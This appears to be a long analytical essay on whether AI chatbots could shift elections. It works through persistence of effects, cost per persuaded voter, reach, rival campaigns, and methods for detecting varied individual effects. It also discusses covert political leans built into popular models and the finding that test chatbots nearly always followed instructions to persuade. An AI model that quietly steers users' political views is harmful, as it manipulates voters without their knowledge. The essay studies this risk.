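The table shows the results for an immediate effect of 3 points and monthly retention of 40%. All the figures are hypothetical.

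| How often | Share left at the next conversation | Equal gains | Ceiling of 20 points | Ceiling of 10 points | Ceiling of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.40 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Weekly | 0.81 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Daily | 0.97 | 101 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

In the last column, repeated conversations only restore the part of the effect that has faded. This would happen if a chatbot repeated the same few facts each time and the first conversation had already persuaded people as much as those facts could. Repetition would still matter because it would maintain the 3-point effect until election day, but it would never raise the effect above 3 points.

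The ceiling hardly affects the monthly figures because most of the effect fades before the next conversation. For weekly conversations, a ceiling of 10 points cuts the projected effect by more than half. The most alarming projections therefore depend most on the ceiling, which nobody has measured.

Gains could also grow. Chen and colleagues think that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. Their experiments involved only one conversation per person, so this is a prediction. It is a reasonable one, because a chatbot that someone has relied on for months may persuade them more than one they first used ten minutes ago in a survey.

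### When fading slows down

A constant fading rate doesn't fit the evidence very well. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten, so an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 points at most. The September 2026 follow-up found 1.9 points, and even the low end of its margin of error is 0.4.

The one-month and ten-month results come from separate studies of different models and issues, so comparing them isn't a clean test. But research on older kinds of persuasion shows a similar pattern. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), a study of partisan news, cites an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces in which about half the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest remained a month later. Part of a shift seems to fade quickly and part of it seems to last.

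A permanent component raises the projection considerably. Suppose that 14% of each 3-point gain is permanent, and that the rest fades quickly enough for total retention to be 40% after a month. Each monthly conversation then adds 0.42 permanent points. Right after the twelfth, the permanent part is 5 points and the temporary part is 3.7, for a total of 8.7, compared with 5 if the whole gain kept fading by 60% a month. If every conversation produced the same gain, the total would never level off.

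The 14% may not be permanent, since nobody has measured the effect after two years. It is also imprecise. Given the margin of error around the 1.9 points, the lasting share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, which would put the permanent part of the effect after a year of monthly conversations between 1 and 9 points. For long-term accumulation, this small lasting share matters more than how much of the effect survives the first month.

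### Two doses of partisan news

Baum and colleagues tried to measure accumulation directly, using news articles instead of chatbots. In November 2017 they recruited 7,393 Americans for a three-wave survey about legalising marijuana, with a week between waves. In each of the first two waves, they randomly assigned some participants to read a Fox News article against legalisation, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. Other participants chose which article to read.

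Under the repeated-conversation model, people who read the Fox article twice should end up further from the control group than people who read it only in the second week. The gap between the two groups of readers should equal whatever is left of the first article's effect.

The results were far too noisy to show whether persuasion accumulates. Only 1,194 people were assigned articles in both waves, and the researchers divided them among nine combinations, with at most 148 people in each. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. That range includes a doubling, no accumulation and a large backlash, so the result isn't evidence that persuasion doesn't accumulate.

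The researchers calculated how many people a proper test would need. Even if the second article added as much as the first and nothing had faded, a simplified experiment on the Fox article would need 11,028 participants, and the full nine-group version 33,083. If half of the first effect had faded before the second article, the difference to detect would be half as big, so the sample would have to be about four times as large. Baum and colleagues conclude that accumulation from partisan media is "effectively unknowable in an experimental framework" without strong modelling assumptions.

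The effect of a single Fox article on marijuana attitudes showed no sign of fading. It was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.22 two weeks later, although participants in this comparison could choose another article in between. Two later experiments tested messages about breaking up big technology companies. An MSNBC video raised the number of companies that people wanted to break up by 0.49, and 0.23 of that remained after a week. A Fox article lowered the number by 0.21, but this effect had practically disappeared a week later. With results this varied, it would be a mistake to apply one retention figure to every message.

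Baum and colleagues review earlier experiments on repeated news, which suggest that the effect of each additional exposure diminishes. In one, a second dose of like-minded partisan news polarised people further, but by less than the first. Another study suggests that repetition may add nothing beyond the first exposure.

Outside experiments, Chu used browser tracking to count the Facebook ads that Dutch voters saw in the two and a half months before the 2021 general election. People who saw more of a party's ads were slightly more likely to vote for it, especially if they knew little about politics. This fits the idea that exposures add up, but the number of ads each person saw wasn't randomly assigned. Parties try to show their ads to people who might support them, so some of the link may arise because those people were already more likely to vote for the party.

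### Repeated conversations with a chatbot

The closest thing to a study of repeated chatbot conversations is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta et al., 2026), a dataset from Italy in which 770 adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model in spring 2025. Each person discussed one topic throughout, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation.

That design can't measure whether effects accumulate. Everyone talked with one of the AI models about their topic, so there was no control group. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views, which people are poor at judging. Adding the ratings together wouldn't show the total change either, because someone who reports a change of 20 every week may have moved steadily in one direction or back and forth. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments,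 not to win people over to a particular position.

Drop-out is another difficulty, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. People who enjoy arguing with a chatbot for a month may react to it differently from those who quit, and real users can quit too. The dataset could still be useful for studying how people's arguments and trust change from week to week.

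None of these studies directly measures whether the effects of persuasive chatbot conversations accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues still list this as a question for future research in the paper on their September 2026 follow-up.

The paper's own data might offer some evidence on whether effects accumulate over repeated conversations. Participants could take part in more than one of the experiments, and some discussed the same issue again. Because the software randomly assigned a persuader or a neutral chat each time, some people may have had two persuasive conversations on an issue while others had one. The paper treats repeat participation as a possible distortion of the main results, not as a test of accumulation. There may also be too few repeat participants to learn much, and they may differ from the others because they chose to come back.

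### What a direct test would need

A proper experiment is much more feasible for chatbots than it was for partisan news, because the effects are larger and researchers can adjust for people's first ratings. It would randomly assign people to one of four groups, with the two conversations a month apart:

- persuasive, then persuasive
- neutral, then persuasive
- persuasive, then neutral
- neutral, then neutral

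Comparing the first two groups after the second conversation shows how much the earlier one contributes. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

*people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

Suppose that one conversation moves people by 10 points, 40% of that effect remains after a month, and the standard deviation is 20 points after adjusting for first ratings. A study would need about 390 people per group to detect the remaining 4-point difference. For a chatbot with a 3-point effect, the remaining difference would be only 1.2 points, and the study would need nearly 4,400 people per group.

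The other two groups show whether the second conversation works as well as the first. If it added only 5 points instead of 10, researchers would need about 500 people in each of the four groups to detect the shortfall. They would have to recruit more to allow for drop-out, but still far fewer than the nearly 77,000 participants in the 2025 UK experiments. Researchers could also randomly assign whether the second conversation repeats the same facts or introduces new ones, since that may determine whether it adds to the original effect or only restores what has faded.

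## From people in a study to a whole population

Even a good experiment on repeated conversations would describe people whom researchers had recruited and paid to talk. In ordinary life, somebody has to get people to talk with the chatbot in the first place, and those who do may pay less attention. An estimate for a whole population has to include both:

*total change = reach × effect per person × field discount × retention − what would have happened anyway*

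Reach is the number of people who hold the conversation. The field discount is the fraction of a survey-experiment effect expected to remain in ordinary life, so a field discount of 14% means 14% of the effect remains. Retention is the share of that effect left on the date that matters, such as election day. To calculate a number of supporters, the effect per person has to be in percentage points of people, not scale points.

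Suppose a campaign gets 200,000 people to talk with a chatbot that added 10 supporters per 100 people in an experiment. With a field discount of 50% and retention of 40%, the campaign gains 200,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4,000 supporters. If it paid for the chatbot by cancelling advertisements that would have won 1,500 supporters, the net gain is 2,500.

It is easy to subtract the last term twice, because an effect measured against a control group already excludes people who would have changed their minds without a message. The only remaining subtraction is for other persuasion that the chatbot replaces, such as the cancelled advertisements in this example.

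### What a persuaded voter costs

In the best-known attempt at this calculation, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for advertising. Their experiments found the two about equally persuasive, so the difference comes from the cost of reaching people and the field discounts.

For advertising, they started from the video about in-state college tuition, which left about 5 percentage points more supporters after five weeks. That figure already includes retention. They assumed that 1% of it would remain in ordinary life, which is one new supporter for every 2,000 viewings. Political practitioners told them that a YouTube ad viewers can't skip had cost about $50 per 1,000 viewings in the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents each. So

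*cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ (lasting effect × field discount) = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100*

For chatbots, they used the same lasting effect of 5 percentage points but kept all of it, a field discount of 100%. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, the survey marketplace | $2.39 | $48 |
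| Ad on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Ad on Meta's platforms with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |

Running the AI accounts for only about 5 cents of each conversation. Almost all the rest is the price of somebody's attention.

The ranking depends on the assumption that ads keep 1% of their effect and chatbots keep 100%. The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, where the median was 14% and the highest was 60%. At the median, advertising costs $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14), or about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbots. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once ads keep a little over 2% of their effect.

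Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because field experiments often find that campaigning has minimal effects, and because experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate how persuasive a message is. A field discount near zero would fit the results for candidates in American general elections. It is harder to defend for a policy like college tuition, since opinions on policies are easier to change. The experts had also answered a slightly different question, about how much of the video's immediate effect would remain one day after somebody saw it as an ad. Applying their answers to the five-week effect assumes that an ad's effect fades as slowly in ordinary life as it did in the experiment.

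Using 14% for chatbots too would raise their cost to about $340 to $530, but this probably overcorrects, because much of an ad's field discount reflects people who look away, and the chatbot estimates count only people who typed something.

Still, it is too generous to assume that 100% of the effect carries over to the field. Participants in the first experiment typed a median of four or five messages, while the two Meta estimates count anyone who typed at least one. If we count only people who typed at least two, the paid Meta ad's cost per persuaded voter rises from $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues also compared transcripts and concluded that people from Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people from Meta, so they acknowledge that they could be overstating the chatbot's effect. If only half of the effect carried over, the chatbots would cost about $96 to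 $147 per persuaded voter.

The other inputs matter less, with one exception:

- **The price of ads.** Google's own figures for unskippable YouTube ads are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 viewings, far below the practitioners' $50. At those prices, advertising would cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1% field discount.
- **The lasting effect.** The paper's appendix puts it at about 7 percentage points instead of 5. This lowers the cost of advertising to about $71 and of chatbots to about $35 to $53, so the ranking stays the same.
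- **Newer models.** In the 2026 follow-up by Chen and colleagues, chatbots increased support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points and a short video by 13.5. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the chatbots' cost by a third, to between $32 and $49, which is still several times the $7 for ads.

Publication in a journal doesn't seem to have changed much. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the version in the Journal of Experimental Political Science gives $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The $100 figure is unchanged, which suggests that the journal version still uses the 1% assumption.

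"Persuaded voter" is also a misleading unit. The 5 percentage points represent people who came to agree that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, and someone can agree with that and still vote as before. Winning a vote for a candidate probably costs much more with either method, and nobody has measured that cost for chatbots.

### Getting people to talk

A low cost per conversation is of limited use to a campaign that can't find many people to have one. The two Meta campaigns show how quickly the audience shrinks:

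| Stage | Ad with no payment | Ad offering $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ad | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Responded | 650 clicks | 248 took the survey |
| Typed at least one statement to the chatbot | 55 | 102 |
| Typed two or more | Not reported | 73 |
| Viewers who typed at least one statement | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Even among the people who reached the chatbot through the paid ad, 59% said nothing, so they saw only its opening question.

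Chen and colleagues projected from the 73 conversations that showing the ad to 130 million American adults on Meta would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Recruiting all of Prolific's 110,000 active American users would yield 5,500 persuaded voters. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 voters under the 1% field discount and 294,000 under the experts' median. The Meta projection is optimistic because it extrapolates from a two-day campaign and because people may respond more readily to a university than to a political party.

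Campaigns can also start conversations by text message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Replying to a text takes less effort than clicking on an ad and then taking a survey, so the response rate could be higher. The Meta figures are therefore a poor guide to response rates for texts.

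People dislike the idea of campaign chatbots, but this may not stop them from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a described campaign contact about an issue they considered highly important. The study randomly varied whether the contact was a human or an AI chatbot and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

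In both countries, people judged contact by AI to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. The researchers do not report that AI made people less willing to take part. When the contact aimed to persuade, people responded more negatively on the same five outcomes, and in the UK they were also less willing to take part.

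These are reactions to an imagined contact, so they can't replace response rates from a real campaign. But they suggest a harm that the formula leaves out. If a campaign contacts a million people and 10,000 reply, the other 990,000 may think a little worse of it. With a net conversion of 5%, the 10,000 conversations gain 500 supporters. The campaign would lose support overall if the contact itself put off more than about one in 2,000 of the people who didn't reply.

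Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them also lowers the field discount. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 60 UK policy stances and found that they were less persuasive when people knew this beforehand. One group saw a card that disclosed the persuasive intent and reproduced the chatbot's instructions word for word. The researchers chose stances on which AI had been especially persuasive in the 2025 UK experiments, so the size of the reduction may not apply to an ordinary mix of issues. But the reduction is a reason to doubt any estimate that keeps 100% of the effect, especially since, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note, rules in the US, EU and UK are moving toward requiring disclosure of AI in political communication.

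### How many conversations would change an election

Imagine an election with 10 million voters in which candidate A is ahead of candidate B by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Each switch from A to B closes the gap by two votes, so 50,000 switches produce a tie. If the net conversion is 5%, B's campaign has to reach a million people, a tenth of all voters:

*people to reach = voters × margin ÷ 2 ÷ net conversion = 10,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000,000*

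Net conversion is the number of people who switch to B minus the number the chatbot pushes toward A, as a share of everyone who has the conversation. It refers to votes on election day outside a study, so it already includes the field discount and retention. The share is of everyone reached, including people who already supported B. If they make up half of those reached, a net conversion of 5% means winning over one in ten of the others.

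The candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of how realistic 5% is. If the two opposing chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, the net conversion for each is a quarter of the difference between the two groups in one candidate's lead over the other. The table shows what those results would mean in the same hypothetical election. The last column assumes a field discount of 50% and retention of 40%.

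| Source of the estimate | Net conversion right after the conversation | Conversations needed with no losses | Conversations needed after discounting and fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 5% | 1.0 million | 5.0 million |
| US | 1.3% | 3.8 million | 19 million |
| Canada | 4.6% | 1.1 million | 5.5 million |
| Poland, runoff | 6.2% | 0.8 million | 4.0 million |

With the American effect, the campaign would need 19 million conversations in a country with 10 million voters. With the Canadian and Polish effects, it would have to talk with around half of the electorate. The net conversions have wide margins of error, and the two assumptions in the last column are guesses. But even if the campaign kept the whole effect, it would need around a million conversations. At the response rate of the paid Meta ad, it would have to show the ad to 113 million people to get a million of them to type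 two statements.

The margin matters as much as the conversion rate. If A led by only 0.1 points, 5,000 switches would be enough, and a campaign with a 5% net conversion rate would need 100,000 conversations. A chatbot could decide an election that close, but so could an ordinary advertising campaign that reached 5 million people and converted one in a thousand.

### Why reach usually matters more than persuasiveness

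Ben Tappin, who worked on both UK studies, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research concentrates on persuasiveness, the less important part of this calculation. The most widely seen digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. So an average message with a huge audience will usually change more minds than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

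The numbers above fit this argument. In the 2026 contest, the AI was nearly three times as persuasive as ordinary people recruited online. That advantage can't make up for the difference in reach, since the YouTube campaign that Chen and colleagues considered would reach about 380 times as many people as Prolific could supply.

Messages that reach more people tend to get less attention from each of them. An ad reaches millions of people partly because it requires so little of them, so the comparison only works if the estimate reduces the effect more for more distracted audiences.

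Others doubt that AI will change many minds, however it reaches people. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan and colleagues expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, and they think durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay look back at the 2024 elections and argue that the predicted effects of generative AI didn't materialise, and that long-standing loyalties and social circumstances influence votes far more. They note that spending in the 2024 American election cycle exceeded $15 billion, even though careful studies keep finding that political ads have small effects.

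I think this evidence is strong on ordinary campaign messages and weaker on chatbots. Many of the predictions Simon and Altay examine concern deepfakes, misinformation and targeted ads rather than long conversations. The absence of an obvious effect in 2024 also doesn't rule out a small one. If AI had moved a national result by half a point, which can decide a close race, it would be almost impossible to separate that shift from the effects of everything else that happened during the campaign.

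### Chatbots that already have an audience

Some chatbots already have many users, which is the best reply to the argument about reach. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by ISD, a group that studies extremism and online manipulation. Somebody who controlled a popular model wouldn't have to pay $2 or $3 to start each conversation, so the cost estimates above wouldn't apply.

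A popular model could also lean the same way in every conversation. If 1,000 canvassers have personal views that push voters 2 points toward one candidate or the other, at random, most of these pushes cancel out. The average shift across all the voters they meet will typically be about 2 ÷ √1,000, or 0.06 points. If 1,000 copies of one model share a 2-point lean, the average shift is 2 points because every push is in the same direction.

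Such a lean could come from the developer's training, from a government or from an intruder. Nyhan and colleagues have doubts about mass persuasion, but they list state control over AI among the more serious political risks because it could build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors who gained control of widely used systems could run persuasion campaigns quickly and on a large scale. Their experiments also suggest that the models would rarely refuse an operator's instruction to persuade. In the first experiment, every chatbot carried out its instructions. In the second, they found one conversation in which Claude declined and discussed both sides instead.

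The 1.2 billion figure counts users, not political conversations. The table shows the net conversion that a politically leaning model would need to produce a tie in the hypothetical election if a quarter of the 10 million voters used a chatbot daily.

| Who the lean affects | Voters reached | Net conversion needed for a 1-point margin | For a 0.1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All daily users | 2.5 million | 2% | 0.2% |
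| The fifth of them who discuss the election | 500,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Half of that fifth, because others use rival models | 250,000 | 20% | 2% |

A 2% effect seems achievable, but it would be enough only if every daily user discussed the election with the same model. The more realistic rows require 10% or 20%, more than the candidate experiments found immediately after a conversation with a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade. A single model's lean could therefore tip a very close race, but it would probably need a much larger political audience, or effects that build up over many conversations, to overturn a 1-point margin.

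### Influence that nobody asked for

All the persuasion effects in these calculations come from chatbots instructed to persuade. A general-purpose chatbot answering a question about taxes has no such instructions, but it might still change people's views through the facts it selects or the order in which it presents arguments.

There is much less direct evidence about ordinary political exchanges with general-purpose chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues state that these exchanges can shift people's views, and cite two studies. Even if the effect is real, 3 or 10 points would be a poor estimate of its size, because the same chatbot might move a conservative user left on one issue and right on another, and a balanced answer might not change the average view at all.

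People also choose what to ask. Someone who types "why is this policy a disaster?" has already picked a side, and the answer may only strengthen that opinion. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI mostly to reinforce existing patterns of behaviour, not transform them. If they are right, the share of people who support a policy could stay the same while people on each side become more certain.

A useful experiment would randomly assign people to different versions of an ordinary assistant, let them ask their own questions, and compare their opinions afterwards with those of people who discussed something else. It would need about 1,900 people per group to detect a 1-point effect on candidate preference, and about 7,600 per group to detect half a point. These figures come from the sample-size formula in the discussion of repeated conversations, using the remaining spread of 11 points in the American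 data.

### When both sides use chatbots

A campaign that gains 50,000 votes from a chatbot wins nothing if its rival does the same. With equal technology, the net change depends on the difference in reach:

*net switches = reach of A × A's net conversion − reach of B × B's net conversion*

Suppose campaign A's chatbot talks with a million people, campaign B's talks with 900,000, and each converts 5% of them. A gains 50,000 supporters and loses 45,000, so its net gain is 5,000, a tenth of what you would estimate from a study of A's chatbot alone.

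Opposing effects can also cancel out within a single voter. In the Polish candidate experiment, the measured changes toward Trzaskowski and Nawrocki were both 5.2 points. The best guess for someone who talked with both chatbots is therefore no net movement, provided the second conversation works as well as the first.

A large experiment that Simon and Altay describe may show the same kind of cancelling in advertising. For six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. They found no effect on turnout, polarisation or how favourably people viewed the candidates. This is good evidence that the ads as a whole made little difference. But the removed ads came from both parties, so the experiment doesn't show that one party could have stopped advertising without losing votes.

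Campaigns can therefore have a strong reason to buy a technology that changes very little overall. If both sides use chatbots, each may be spending money just to avoid falling behind.

The effects of opposing campaigns don't always cancel out. One side may have more money or a better model. The two campaigns may reach different people, or one may start earlier and lose more of its effect before the vote. In a local election or a referendum on an obscure question, there may be only one organised campaign. And if a popular assistant leans toward one candidate without anyone noticing, the other campaign has no reason to respond.

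### When a chatbot replaces something else

A neutral control group is the right comparison for testing whether a conversation persuades people. To estimate the effect on a whole population, we also need to know what people would otherwise have done with that time. Some would have watched television or talked to a friend, which might also have influenced them.

*effect of switching to a chatbot = effect of the chatbot − effect of whatever it replaced*

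Suppose a chatbot moves people 5 points toward a policy. If they use it instead of watching a news programme that would have moved them 3 points the same way, the switch adds only 2 points. If the programme would have moved them 3 points in the opposite direction, the switch adds 8. The population effect can therefore be smaller or larger than the experimental one, depending on what the chatbot replaces. The experimental effect needs no correction for people who would otherwise have read nothing about politics.

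The benefit of spending a campaign budget on chatbots also depends on what the money would otherwise have achieved. At $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, a million dollars spent on chatbots persuades roughly 14,000 to 21,000 people. If ads cost $100 per persuaded voter, the same money would persuade 10,000, so switching from ads to chatbots would persuade about 4,000 to 11,000 more people. If ads cost $7, they would persuade about 140,000, and switching would persuade at least 119,000 fewer.

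An experiment modelled on the one with Facebook and Instagram ads could measure much of this at once. Researchers could pay randomly chosen chatbot users to stop asking political questions for the six weeks before an election, then compare their opinions and reported votes with those of users who carried on. The result would reflect people's normal level of attention and whatever they turned to instead of the chatbot. The experiment would still miss effects that spread from users to their friends, and it might need tens of thousands of participants if the average effect is as small as the sceptics expect.

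## Whether a small average hides large individual changes

An average effect of 3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that the conversation moved everybody by 3 points, or that it moved 3 people in every 100 from one end of the scale to the other and didn't affect the rest. In the first case, hardly anyone thinks very differently afterwards, although some may have crossed the midpoint. In the second, a few people reversed their opinion in ten minutes, and it would be worth finding out who they are and what happened in their conversations.

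Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between these extremes. One might move a tenth of people by 30 points, or move half of them 9 points toward its position and the other half 3 points away. The average effect is 3 points in both cases. This variation between people is called effect heterogeneity, and it is much harder to measure than the average.

### Why nobody can observe one person's effect

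The effect of a conversation on one person is the difference between two ratings:

*individual effect = rating after the conversation − rating the same person would have given without it*

Each participant gives only one of these ratings. A control group supplies the missing rating on average, but not for any particular person.

The before–after change is no substitute, because individual ratings drift a lot without any persuasion, even when opinions are very stable. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with chatbots, the before and after ratings in the control group had a correlation of 0.94, which is very high. Take a hypothetical control group with the same correlation and a standard deviation of 25 points both times:

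*standard deviation of changes = 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.94)) ≈ 8.7*

About one in eight of these people rises by 10 points or more, even though nobody has tried to persuade them. If a chatbot also raised everyone by exactly 3 points, about one in five would rise by at least 10 points, and more than a third would end up lower than they started. Someone looking at the individual changes would conclude that the chatbot was powerful for some people and backfired for others, even though it had the same effect on everyone.

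Regression to the mean makes the list even more misleading. If the average rating in this group is 45, people who first answer 5 will rise by 2.4 points on average without any persuasion, and people who first answer 85 will fall by the same amount. So the chatbot will seem to work best on the people who disagree with it most, even if it doesn't.

### Comparing subgroups

Researchers usually look for differences in how people respond by calculating the average effect separately for different groups, such as men and women or supporters and opponents. Random assignment still makes treated and control participants comparable within each group, as long as researchers define the groups by something they measured before the conversation.

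The effects of political messages tend to differ only modestly between recipients. In the 59 advertising experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, the effects were small regardless of who received the message. In the 2026 contest between AI and humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was clearly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of 49 subgroups based on demographics, politics and psychology. This result compares two persuaders, so it doesn't directly show how much the AI's own effect varied.

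A person's starting position makes the most consistent difference. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. The lead was also slightly smaller for people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for people who knew less). In *The AI's Poker Face*, initial opponents moved more in two of the three chatbot conditions.

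Similar average effects across groups don't prove that individuals respond alike. If 3% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans each moved 100 points and nobody else moved, a comparison by party would show a 3-point effect in both groups and no difference between them. Researchers can only find differences related to traits they measured, and the survey may not have measured whatever makes some people unusually persuadable.

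Comparisons between subgroups are also imprecise. When a study splits its sample in half, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves is twice the margin on the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Testing dozens of groups can also produce false positives. Even if the effect were the same in every group, 49 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three apparent differences on average.

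### Comparing the spread of ratings

A conversation that affects a few people enormously should spread the ratings out, even if nobody knows in advance who those people are. Take a hypothetical chatbot that moves 1% of people by 80 points and doesn't affect anyone else. The average rises by only 0.8 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and the people who move are a random cross-section of the sample, then

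*new variance = 25² + 0.01 × 0.99 × 80² = 625 + 63 = 688*

The new standard deviation is the square root of 688, or about 26.2. If the original ratings are bell-shaped, a study with 1,000 people per group has roughly a one in three chance of detecting this increase in the standard deviation. With 5,000 per group, the chance is about 90%, compared with only about one in three for detecting the 0.8-point rise in the average from the final ratings. Comparing the spread of ratings can therefore detect a rare, large effect that comparing averages misses.

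On a scale that stops at 100, only people who start at 20 or below can rise by 80 points, so the 1% who do can't be a random cross-section. If they all go from 10 to 90, they start far below the average and end far above it, so the standard deviation rises only from 25 to 25.1. Detecting that increase would take more than 200,000 people per group.

Having first ratings makes this method usable, because researchers can then compare the spread of before–after changes in the persuaded group with the spread in the control group. Both groups contain the same noise, so extra spread in the persuaded group suggests that the effects vary. The table uses the 8.7-point spread of changes calculated above.

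| What researchers compare (hypothetical) | Standard deviation without persuasion | Standard deviation with persuasion | People per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ratings, if the 1% are a random cross-section | 25.0 | 26.2 | About 3,600 |
| Final ratings, if the 1% all go from 10 to 90 | 25.0 | 25.1 | More than 200,000 |
| Before–after changes | 8.7 | 11.8 | A few hundred |

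A simpler check is to count the people in each group who moved more than, say, 50 points. In a study with 1,000 people per group, this chatbot would move about ten people that far. The control group shows how many such changes to expect from slider slips and careless answers. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data from their 2026 experiments, so other researchers could run this check.

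Large effects on a few people are easier to detect than moderate effects on many. If a chatbot moves half of people by 6 points and doesn't move the rest, the standard deviation of changes rises only from 8.7 to 9.2, and detecting that increase would take about 2,400 people per group.

An unchanged or narrower spread isn't proof of equal effects either, because the full formula has another term:

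*variance with persuasion = variance without it + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance between the effects and the ratings without persuasion*

The covariance is negative when people with low ratings move up the most, and it can outweigh the variance of the effects. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, two people who started 40 points apart would be expected to end about 41 points apart. After talking with the chatbot that had the strongest effect on opponents, they would be expected to end only about 31 points apart, so the effects varied from person to person but brought opinions closer together.

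### Comparing percentiles

Researchers can also compare the two groups at several percentiles of the ratings. They might find that the 90th percentile is 80 in the control group and 88 in the persuaded group, while the 10th percentile is 12 in both. These figures alone don't show that the chatbot moved its keenest supporters by 8 points and left its opponents alone, because the conversations may have changed how people rank within the group.

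That conclusion holds only if the conversation doesn't change people's rank order. For example, three people might answer 20, 50 and 80 without a conversation, and 80, 50 and 20, respectively, after one. Every percentile is the same in both cases, even though the conversation moved two of the three people by 60 points.

Percentile comparisons are still useful to a developer or regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot increases the number of people with extreme views. Comparing the top and bottom of the two distributions shows this, but not what views those people would have held without the chatbot.

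### Putting limits on the share affected

Even a randomised trial can't identify the share of people who do better with a treatment than without it, unless researchers make strong assumptions that they can't test, according to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023). *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the same point about the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, and adds that a treatment with an average effect of zero may harm some people. The data can still set a minimum and a maximum for each share, without any assumption about how individuals rank.

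With a yes-or-no outcome, such as supporting a policy, the limits are short enough to write down:

*minimum share won over = supporters with persuasion − supporters without it (or zero, if that is negative)*

*maximum share won over = supporters with persuasion, or non-supporters without it, whichever is smaller*

*Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) extends this approach to outcomes with many values, such as earnings, and shows how to bound the share of people who gain or lose from a treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bounds are the same as those Jun and Lee derived for the persuasion rate.

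These ranges are often too wide to be useful, but information collected before the conversation can narrow them greatly. In the hypothetical study below, 60% of people initially oppose a policy and 40% favour it.

| Starting position | Final support, control group | Final support, persuaded group | Won over | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed (60% of people) | 5% | 15% | 10% to 15% | 0% to 5% |
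| In favour (40% of people) | 95% | 97% | 2% to 5% | 0% to 3% |
| Everybody, from the rows above | 41% | 47.8% | 6.8% to 11% | 0% to 4.2% |
| Everybody, ignoring starting positions | 41% | 47.8% | 6.8% to 47.8% | 0% to 41% |

If researchers ignore people's initial ratings, they can't rule out that the chatbot put off up to 41% of people while winning over even more. Grouping people by their initial ratings lowers that limit to 4.2%, because few people in the control group changed sides.

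The method has two weaknesses. It counts only people who cross a line, so it misses somebody who goes from 51 to 100. The limits are also estimated from a sample, so each has its own margin of error, which matters most when the share affected is tiny.

### Several conversations with the same person

Researchers could also have each participant discuss several issues, with software randomly making each conversation persuasive or neutral. Someone whose views shift a lot in every persuasive conversation, but not in the neutral ones, is probably easier to persuade than most people. Researchers can then estimate each person's average effect from half of their conversations and check whether it predicts the effect in the other half. If it doesn't, most of the apparent differences between people were noise.

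Estimating one person's effect takes a lot of data. With a spread of 8.7 points in ordinary changes, an estimate from ten persuasive and ten neutral conversations would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. That is precise enough to identify people who routinely move 30 points, but not to distinguish someone who moves 2 points from someone who moves 5.

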